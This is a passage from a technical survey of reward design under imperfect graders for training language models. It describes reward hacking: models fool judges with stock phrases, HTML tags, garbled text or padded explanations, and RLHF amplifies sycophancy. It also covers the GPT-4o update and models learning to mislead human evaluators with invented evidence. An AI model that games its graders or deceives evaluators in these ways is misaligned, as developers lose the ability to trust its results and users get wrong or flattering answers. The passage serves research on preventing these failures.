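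When developers have no answer key, some treat the model's own most common answer as correct. In an experiment by Zuo and others that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of these majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. This was because most wrong attempts didn't match the majority answer, so they correctly received no reward. But in a longer run by He and others, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the model's reward kept rising.

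### How grader errors change the optimal answer

Let FP be the probability that the grader accepts a wrong answer and FN the probability that it rejects a correct one. If these rates are the same for all answers, the grader accepts an answer whose correctness probability is $p$ with probability

$$p(1-\text{FN}) + (1-p)\,\text{FP} = \text{FP} + p(1-\text{FN}-\text{FP}).$$

If FP + FN is below 1, the probability of earning the reward rises with $p$, so the answer most likely to be correct is also the most likely to be rewarded. If the sum is exactly 1, the grader accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so its verdicts carry no information. If the sum is above 1, the grader accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, and the answer least likely to be correct becomes optimal.

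Uniform errors therefore don't change which answer is best, but they do change when the system should abstain. Suppose the grader always recognises "I don't know" and the error penalty sets the answering threshold at $t$. Answering earns more than abstaining when the chance of acceptance is above $t$, which means

$$p > \frac{t-\text{FP}}{1-\text{FP}-\text{FN}}.$$

For $t = 0.75$, the required correctness probabilities are:

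| FP | FN | Answer when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.3 | never |

In the last row, even an answer that is certain to be correct has only a 70% chance of acceptance, so the optimal policy is always to abstain. A developer who combines a strict checker with a large error penalty could get a model that never answers. False positives have the opposite effect. With FP at 0.2, the optimal policy is to answer even with a 31% chance of being wrong, although the developer meant to allow at most 25%.

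A developer who knows both rates can correct the reward by subtracting FP from the grader's 1 or 0 and dividing by 1 − FP − FN. The average reward is then exactly $p$. With both rates at 0.1, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.125 and a rejected one gets −0.125, and a reward of $t$ for "I don't know" restores the intended threshold. The corrected rewards grow larger as FP + FN approaches 1, which makes training noisier. The correction also fails if the error rates differ between answers.

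If a judge's error rates depend on the answer, they can change which answer has the highest expected reward. Suppose a judge accepts a certain phrase 60% of the time, whatever the question, and both error rates are 0.1 for all other answers. The phrase then has a higher expected reward than any honest answer whose probability $p$ of being correct is below 0.625, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.6.

With an error penalty of 1, the phrase earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so it also scores higher than "I don't know". With a penalty of 3, it loses 0.6 on average, so abstaining is better. Error penalties therefore help deter tricks that only sometimes fool the judge, but no penalty deters a model from using a phrase that the judge always accepts.

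### Random errors in training

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error affects training more than how often it occurs. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. Random errors mostly slow learning. Lv and others reversed the grader's verdicts on 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Here FP and FN are both 0.4, so right answers still get a higher average reward than wrong ones, but the gap is only a fifth of its normal size. With half the verdicts reversed, the model learned nothing, as the formula predicts.

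Errors harmed other models more. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning. In another study by El Mansouri and others, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. They trained the models for a fixed number of passes through the data, with a KL penalty. Grader errors shrink the differences in reward but not this penalty, so the optimal policy stays closer to the starting model, and longer training won't necessarily recover the lost points.

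False positives also appear to do more harm than false negatives. In the programming experiments in *Rate or Fate?*, the false positive and false negative rates added up to 0.7 in two versions of the grader. The model scored 16.0 when most grading errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without grading errors.

The evidence that random errors are harmless is weaker than these scores suggest, because a model can improve on a popular test even when the reward is useless. Completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from other families improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the reason, but the model may have seen the test before. When given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could fill in the rest for 54.6% of the problems. In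 Gupta and Joshi's review, 44 of the 46 studies that train a model use one from the Qwen family.

### Errors a model can learn to trigger

If a grader makes the same mistake whenever a response has some feature, the model can learn to exploit it. Egashira and others built such mistakes into a checker for arithmetic questions, and Gupta and Joshi summarise the results. When the checker also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When it instead accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model didn't learn to use a feature that worked only half the time, which makes sense if its real attempts at the questions were right more often than that.

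Models can also learn to avoid false negatives. When a checker rejected answers in English, for example, a model learned to answer in Chinese. The answers stay correct and earn the reward, but users may not be able to read them.

Model judges have flaws like this even when nobody adds them deliberately. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was given the problem, the correct answer and the model's response, and scored the response from 1 to 5. The models still learned to get undeservedly high scores by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags. The table gives their true accuracy.

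| Training | 0.5-billion-parameter model | 1.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Rule-based grader | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Model judge | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Model judge with a KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Model judge with gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The larger model did worst with the unprotected judge, ending far below where it had started. As a remedy, Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularisation, which steers training away from behaviour whose reward changes sharply when the model changes slightly. It helped more than the KL penalty, but both models were still less accurate than those trained with simple rules, which suit GSM8K unusually well because its answers are plain numbers.

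Making a judge more accurate doesn't necessarily make it harder to fool. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a judge on marked examples. Among answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, the share of correct answers it recognised rose from 49% to 62%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But when they used it to train a model, the model learned to exploit it, and average accuracy on the mathematics tests peaked at 55.6%, compared with 57.3% with the original judge. Empty characters and garbled text could fool every judge they tested that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, but judges that gave a verdict directly were much harder to fool.

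Larger judges can have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi report that a single symbol or a stock opening raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. In one training run with a judge that had this weakness, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

### Wrong programs that pass the tests

A grader can also have flaws that a model doesn't learn to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied programming tests that accept the same wrong programs every time, and registered the main analysis before collecting the results. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 tasks from MBPP. In five runs, a program earned the reward if it passed the original tests, about three per task. In five other runs, it had to pass about 105 automatically generated tests per task instead.

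After 400 steps, Zhang tested both versions on 292 new tasks with the larger kind of test set. The version trained with more tests did only 0.20 percentage points better, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The registered plan set 1.5 points as the limit for calling the harm negligible.

The original tests rewarded many wrong programs. On the tasks where a check before training had found gaps in the tests, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the larger test sets, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed and judged just under half to be wrong. Many of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty. The gaps also made the training reward misleading, since it was 8.37 points higher with the original tests.

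Rewarding wrong programs did little harm because a wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a correct one, so when the model produces both, training does not favor the wrong one. The mistakes also differed from task to task, whereas a word like "python" would be rewarded on every task. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake, and their share of the rewarded programs did not grow during training.

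Two other small models produced the same large share of genuinely wrong programs, and the share of rewarded mistakes did not grow in either. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training, either of which might give a model more opportunity to find a general trick.

A model also can't trigger errors in the answer key at will, but they can still do gradual harm. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers in the key with wrong ones the model had given. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was.

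### Checking the reasons as well as the answer

Most experiments can only estimate how far a grader's score departs from the true score. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task where a program can calculate both scores. The model had to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, and a program could work out exactly which features determined the decision. The true score was high if the explanation cited every feature in one minimal set of reasons and few irrelevant features.

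They trained a 4-billion-parameter model using the exact score, and then using graders that each had one flaw. Before this training, the model's true score was 0.731. Where the table has two figures, they come from two runs.

| What the grader did | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Gave the exact score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checked only that the cited features were enough to fix the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
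| Rewarded relevant features but ignored irrelevant ones | 0.692 |
| Checked only the word "allow" or "block" | 0.714 |
| Misread whether the answer cited each feature, 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misread whether the answer cited each feature, 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Used a security policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Used a language model to identify the cited features | 0.865 |

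The second and third rows are cases of reward hacking. Neither grader penalized irrelevant features, so the model padded its explanations, citing eight features when three determined the decision. The grader in the second row gave the padded explanations 0.940 on average, although their true score was 0.667.

The grader that checked only the decision gave nearly all responses the same reward, because the model already got the decision right almost every time. In 137 of the 150 training steps, the model had no difference in reward to learn from, and its explanations didn't improve.

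A missing rule made the grader's scores much too low but did little harm, because the grader still mostly scored better explanations above worse ones, and training depends on these comparisons. Misreading features did more harm because it often put explanations in the wrong order. With a 15% error rate per feature, about 80% of the explanations had at least one misread feature.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment in the second row with other models and training software. The flawed grader led to a lower true score than exact grading in all ten repeats, and the difference was clear in seven. The loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment. The researchers could not explain why the losses differed from the original, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

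### Long answers

A long answer is rarely all right or all wrong, so graders often split it into separate claims and check each one against search results. The developer still has to combine these verdicts into a single reward, and the method of combining them determines how much the system should say to maximize it.

One option is to reward precision, the share of claims that are correct. If the system's claims have correctness probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the expected precision is the average of these probabilities, and adding a claim with a below-average probability lowers it. The system can therefore maximize expected precision by stating only the claim it is most sure of. Rewarding recall, the share of the relevant facts that the answer includes, has the opposite effect, because extra claims never lower recall.

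Another option is to give a reward of 1 if every claim is correct and 0 otherwise. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with ten claims gets the reward 60% of the time and one with fifty claims only 8% of the time. This favors short answers even more. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such a reward, together with penalties for format and information density.

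One compromise, based on the scheme for abstentions, is to give 1 point for each correct claim and deduct λ for each wrong one. The optimal answer then includes exactly the claims whose probability of being correct is above the usual threshold $t$. But the system could still raise its score by adding true but irrelevant claims.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, ran into these problems in practice. Training for precision made their model's answers much shorter. Detailed answers, on the other hand, could be irrelevant. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in one of their early experiments replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They settled on the reward

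$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, B,$$

where $F$ is the number of correct claims and $T$ the total number. $B$ is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. Here λ and μ are weights for detail and overall quality, so this λ is not the error penalty.

The weight on detail, λ, affects how likely a claim must be to be correct before adding it raises the expected reward. Suppose 18 of an answer's 20 claims are correct and the system is considering one more. With no weight on detail, the extra claim raises the expected reward only if its probability of being correct is above 0.86. This threshold falls to 0.77 when λ = 0.1 and to 0.40 when λ = 1. These figures use natural logarithms and assume the claim doesn't affect the judge's preference. A developer who wants detailed answers can therefore end up rewarding claims that are probably false.

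Across six sets of questions, training with this reward reduced the share of false claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points and increased the number of correct claims by 23%. A model judge preferred the new answers to the original model's more than half the time. Chen and colleagues used VeriScore to check claims in both training and the final test, though in different versions. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model learning to make claims that VeriScore tends to accept.

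Checking claims online is also slow. VeriScore originally took about two minutes per response. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running many checks at once. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searching during training. It rewards the model for covering a prepared checklist of facts and uses a second model to estimate whether the first model's claims are true. The checklist contains verified facts that the starting model could already express, so the reward for completeness doesn't push the model to make claims beyond its knowledge.

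Researchers haven't settled which kind of reward works best. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for instance, compares its method with Chen and colleagues' reward and with a binary reward that checks the response against retrieved documents.

### Rubrics

A rubric can cover qualities that a count of true claims misses, such as clarity and safety, but it also gives the model more ways to earn points without improving the answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*: the judge can misapply the criteria, or the criteria can leave out something important.

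To study the first cause, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, checked the answers against the rubric's criteria in some runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in others. A panel of three frontier models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

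Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly earning the model points that all three panel members said the model had not met. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% under the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong one. On science questions, it rose from 63% to 75% under the weak judge and stayed between 19% and 28% under the strong one.

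Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weak judge made them about seven times as often. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied something it should have stated, or when it was merely on the right topic.

The difference between the judges also appeared on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with its own rubrics. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, while the one trained with the strong judge reached 0.316. The judges' own scores were fairly close when Mahmoud and colleagues compared their verdicts with those of medical experts. On a measure that combines accuracy on met and unmet criteria, the weak judge scored 76.3 and the strong one 80.2, about the same as the panel members. A modest difference between judges on a fixed set of answers can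 therefore matter a lot when a model is trained against them.

The strong judge did not solve the second problem. For the medical questions, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from before and after training. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. The trained model's answers were almost three times as long as the original's. On a scale from 1 to 7, they scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

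Some of this reversal may come from the instructions for judging without a rubric. These required the panel to rate a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors, which favoured the original model's style. But the lower score for factual correctness would matter to patients whatever length of answer they preferred.

The likely explanation is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight was on things the answer should contain and only 9% on things it should avoid. Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria, nine that each require a particular fact and one that requires the answer to contain no false statements. An extra paragraph with a 30% chance of supplying one more of these facts adds 0.03 to the expected reward. If it also has a 20% chance of introducing the answer's first false statement, that subtracts only 0.02, so including the paragraph still raises the expected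 reward. Once the answer contains one false statement, further ones don't lower the reward.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that longer answers tended to meet more of the criteria about what to include, but they did not test whether changing the weights would stop the padding. They suggest testing this and adding criteria about what to avoid. Such criteria are harder to write, because a developer can list the facts a good answer needs but not every way an answer could mislead.

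## Answers judged by people, and answers people cannot check

When a question has no answer key, developers often ask people to judge the answers. The reward is 1 if the judge accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. An answer's expected reward is the probability that the judge accepts it, so the optimal policy gives whichever answer the judge is most likely to accept.

Suppose a system knows the true answer to a question, but the answer sounds odd and a judge would accept it only 70% of the time. The judge would accept a false answer with a neat explanation 80% of the time. The policy that maximizes approval always gives the false answer. Over a thousand such questions, it gets every one wrong and earns about 100 more approvals than an honest policy.

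Penalising rejected answers makes this worse. With an error penalty of 3, the false answer earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average, "I don't know" earns 0, and the true answer earns the least, 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2.

Occasional expert checks help. Suppose an expert who always finds the truth reviews a random share $q$ of the answers and overrules the judge. On average, the true answer then earns $0.7(1-q) + q$ and the false one $0.8(1-q)$, so the true answer earns more once $q$ is above 1/11, or about 9%. But this only works if some expert can find the truth.

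### When judges prefer agreement

Asking people to judge every training answer would cost too much, so developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. Training a language model with these predictions as rewards is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses when RLHF makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to endorse a user's false belief.

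In a simple case, every response either agrees with the user or corrects them, and judges prefer agreement in 60% of comparisons. The standard statistical model of such choices gives agreement a reward ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than correction. Under a KL penalty of strength $\tau$, the optimal policy multiplies the starting odds of agreeing by $e^{0.41/\tau}$. If the model starts out agreeing 10% of the time and $\tau = 0.1$, the judges' mild preference raises that rate to about 87%.

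Real agreeing responses vary in reward, as do correcting ones. In general, training increases agreement exactly when the average of $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is a response's reward, is higher among the starting model's agreeing responses than among its correcting ones. When $\tau$ is small, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can dominate their average.

When $\tau$ is large, only the average rewards matter, and the side with the higher average may not be the one that wins more comparisons. Suppose judges prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is obviously better. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the strong preference for correction in the tenth pair makes agreement's average reward about 0.1 lower, so weak training makes the model agree less.

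Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia measured how often real reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. They added such a belief to factual questions and, for each question, generated 64 responses that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring response from a larger set led to more agreement, while on the others it led to less.

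They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep the model from agreeing more than it did before training. In the 60% example, it would be 0.41, which cancels the judges' bias. They prove that this changes the result of training as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The method also requires a program that detects agreement reliably, and a model could learn to agree in ways the program misses, for instance by emphasising facts that support the user's view.

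### The GPT-4o update of 2025

This problem appeared in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI did not publish an experiment separating their effects, so the account doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

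The tests before release missed the problem partly because they also measured approval, and a model that has learned to please users will do well on such tests. A small group of users tried the new model and liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the users' response.

### More convincing without being more correct

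People can spot flattery if they look for it, but a model can also earn approval by making its mistakes harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using models with 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by 2026 standards.

One model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was correct. Another model wrote programs. Computing students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

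Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the passages, one that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments and one based on users' general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded passing each task's two simplest tests, because a pilot study showed that people relied on a few simple tests. The false positive rates below are the shares of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

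| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. With the reward in the first row, the evaluators' verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, up from 42.9% before it and worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random between two options.

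After training, the model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and gave more consistent arguments for them. Its wrong programs became harder to read and more often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, accuracy rose and the model misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Evaluators with more time might have caught more errors, but developers who collect ratings also have to limit their raters' time.

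### Sycophancy in current models

Models released in 2026 still change their answers to match a user's suggestion, some far more often than others. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four of them on multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. Half of the suggestions corrected a mistake the model had made, so these figures are not rates of false agreement.

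Opus 5 also ignored more good advice. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions not to be sycophantic also made models less willing to follow trustworthy sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user. A developer who penalises agreement therefore needs to test whether the model still accepts valid corrections.

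In another experiment, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. A user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases, which is evidence against the idea that the models agree in order to please whoever is reading. Approval rewards could still be the cause, because training could have produced a habit of agreeing that persists even when the user won't see the answer.

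Agreement also depends on how the user asks. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions with no correct answer, such as what to name a cat. On average, "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" got 27 points more agreement than the same sentence ending in "right?". Part of this gap arises because "maybe" weakens the claim, making it easier to accept, but the gap was still 21 points with a wording that limited this effect.

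In five of the six main model families, the newest models agreed less when the user added "right?" than when the user asked a neutral question, whereas the oldest agreed about as much or more. But stating a preference without the tag, as in "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", increased agreement in 105 of the 106 models. A test that always uses "right?" could therefore make sycophancy look fixed in a model that still agrees more when the user states a preference in other words.

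Parikh also tested published copies of four open models from different stages of training. Post-training is the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. None of the copies from before post-training agreed clearly more with "maybe?" than with "right?", but all four final versions did, by 10 to 28 points. These results suggest that the behaviour appears during post-training, but they don't identify its cause, because post-training includes more than approval rewards.

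### Eliciting latent knowledge

In all these cases, someone with enough time could have found the correct answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, is about questions where the system has information its judges cannot get.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions, and people approve the plans whose forecasts look good. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake looks just as good on camera as one that protects it. But to forecast the picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the swap somewhere in its calculations. They therefore add a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter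 on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms, which gives the answer $k(x)$. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer, $h(x)$. The reporter gets a reward of 1 for matching the person's label, which is $h(x)$. People are right about all the training cases, so $k(x) = h(x)$ and both reporters always get 1. If a thief later fools the camera in a way nobody could notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the simulator reports that it is safe.

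Adding a million more training cases of this kind would leave the two reporters tied. If the labels contain mistakes, more data favours the simulator. For example, if people mislabel 2% of the cases and the simulator predicts these mistakes perfectly, it earns an average of 1, while the translator earns 0.98. To get the translator, the developer needs cases where the label is correct but the simulated person would be wrong, or a reason to expect training to produce the translator despite the tie.

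#### Better training data

Christiano and colleagues test each remedy by trying to describe a case in which it fails. In the first remedy, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get some of these cases wrong, but one that simulates an extremely thorough observer, who checks for every trick a person could devise, would get them right. That reporter would still miss tricks that depend on physics no person understands.

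AI assistants could help people understand more and so label harder cases correctly. However, training a large network to predict well may cost much less than training assistants to explain what it has learned. If so, people on a limited budget would still understand less than the network had learned.

A more speculative method would search directly for the model of the world that best helps people predict, and have them adopt it. Christiano and colleagues object that this model might not contain anything recognisable as a diamond or a robber. People could then use it to predict the video but not to label whether the diamond was in the room.

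#### Penalties on the reporter

A developer could instead leave the data alone and penalise features that the human simulator is likely to have. The table summarises their proposals.

| Penalise a reporter for | Why this might favour the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Being complicated | It needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts, not a full model of a person | With a large enough predictor, the dictionary is more complicated than the model of a person |
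| Using a lot of computation | It can reuse the predictor's work | The training cases may be easy enough that simulating a person takes little work |
| Relying on the last steps of the forecast | The predictor works out the theft before it works out the final video | The reporter may find out that people will be fooled before it finds out whether the theft happens |
| Working with many different predictors | It fits only one predictor, whereas the simulator needs only a video | The simulator can memorise its own predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
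| Giving inconsistent answers to similar cases | The simulator reports tampering only when people could notice it | The reporter can learn to pass every consistency check that people can apply |

The Alignment Research Center later ran a prize for further ideas, and its *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward without answering more truthfully, by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider.

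These counterexamples show how a method could fail, but not how likely that is. Christiano and colleagues think a reporter trained only on easy questions might well answer hard ones honestly, but they want a method that works in the worst case. They thought combining penalties on computation with consistency checks might still succeed. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

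### Debate

Another approach is to reward a second system for helping the judge. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. In one version, one system gives an answer and the other criticises it. If the judge accepts the answer with probability $r$, the answerer earns $r$ and the critic earns $1 - r$.

Let $a(y, c)$ be the probability that the judge accepts answer $y$ after hearing critique $c$. The critic earns most by choosing the critique that makes this probability as low as possible, so the best answer is the one that maximises

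$$\min_c a(y, c).$$

A true answer is the best one to give if the judge is more likely to accept it after its most damaging critique than to accept any false answer after its own. In the opening example, a critic might reduce acceptance of the true answer only from 70% to 65%, but reduce acceptance of the false one from 80% to 30% by pointing out its flaw. The true answer would then be accepted more often. But if the critic could also persuade the judge to reject the true answer, and its acceptance fell to 25%, the false answer would again be accepted more often.

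#### Training with a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the strongest recent evidence for debate as a training reward. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard competition mathematics. The model played both answerer and critic, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them in the debate reward, so they could measure when the model was fooling the judge.

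| Reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the answer alone | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Program checks the answer against the key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. More importantly, a critic kept accuracy near its peak later in training, when it otherwise fell even as the reward kept rising. This stability is useful where there is no answer key, because the developer then can't tell when to stop training. Some of it may just reflect slower training, since Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the learning rate for debate and spent only half of each batch on answers.

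In early runs, the critic learned to fool the judge instead. The judge favoured long arguments, so the critic wrote longer critiques and won on almost every problem, whether or not the answer was correct. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but they note that a short critique may leave out details the judge needs. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and others in which accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

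#### How well judges follow a debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested the judges rather than the training in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of true and false claims about little-known scientific and technological developments and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides. By design, about half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic.

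Debate increased the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Reading the arguments of a single adviser, who might be defending either claim, did not help. On average, judges favoured the false claim before the debate and narrowly favoured the true one after it, so a debater who could choose its side would have done slightly better by arguing for the truth. But 57.6% is not far above chance, so on many questions the false side would probably still earn more. Combining judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy further, from 45.8% to 65.3% in a separate comparison.

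The results for model judges were mixed. In a version where the models had no assigned beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although this drop could be due to chance. A developer who wants to replace human judges with a model therefore has to test that particular model.

How well debate works also depends on the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight game in which debate did best when the gap was held fixed, but every game worked less well as the overseen system grew stronger. Christiano and colleagues argue that even if debate worked as intended, it would not solve the problem they study, because the system may have learned facts that no practical explanation could convey to the judge.

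### Prover-verifier games

A prover-verifier game trains the judge as well. One model, the prover, gives an answer along with a demonstration, and a smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely the answer is to be correct. In a simplified version of the rewards, a "helpful" prover receives the verifier's score when its answer is correct and nothing otherwise, while a "sneaky" prover receives the score only when its answer is wrong. The developer trains the verifier on questions with known answers, so it gradually learns to reject the sneaky prover's wrong answers.

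Once training is finished, the developer can use the verifier's score as a reward on questions without an answer key. A true answer then earns the highest reward if its best demonstration scores higher than the best demonstration of any false answer. Some questions meet this condition easily. A system that says 91 is not prime can show that 7 × 13 = 91, and no false factorisation would pass the same check. Forecasts and medical opinions can rarely be supported so conclusively.

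Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tested the idea at OpenAI in 2024, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained provers and verifiers on school mathematics problems and also asked people with limited time to judge the solutions. As the provers' training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. This suggests that solutions written for a small model to check can also be easier for people to check. But it also shows that practice against a verifier can produce errors that people miss, a risk similar to the one Wen and colleagues found. One drawback was that a prover trained only to be correct solved more problems.

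The main weakness is that the verifier needs known answers to learn from. The payoffs don't ensure that it will be as reliable on questions whose answers nobody knows, or against a stronger prover that finds tricks the sneaky prover never tried.

### Rewarding agreement between systems

If no judge can check an answer, a developer can compare it with another system's answer. The simplest rule gives 1 point when the two systems agree. But two systems that always answer "yes" would earn the maximum score.

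Peer prediction avoids this by rewarding an answer for what it reveals about the other system's answer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser developed the method in 2005 for human raters, such as people reviewing products, and used a proper scoring rule for the predictions. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a simpler payoff for yes-or-no questions in 2013. It gives a point if the two answers to the same question match, and deducts a point if one system's answer to a second question matches the other's answer to a third:

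$$\mathbf{1}[a_1 = b_1] - \mathbf{1}[a_2 = b_3].$$

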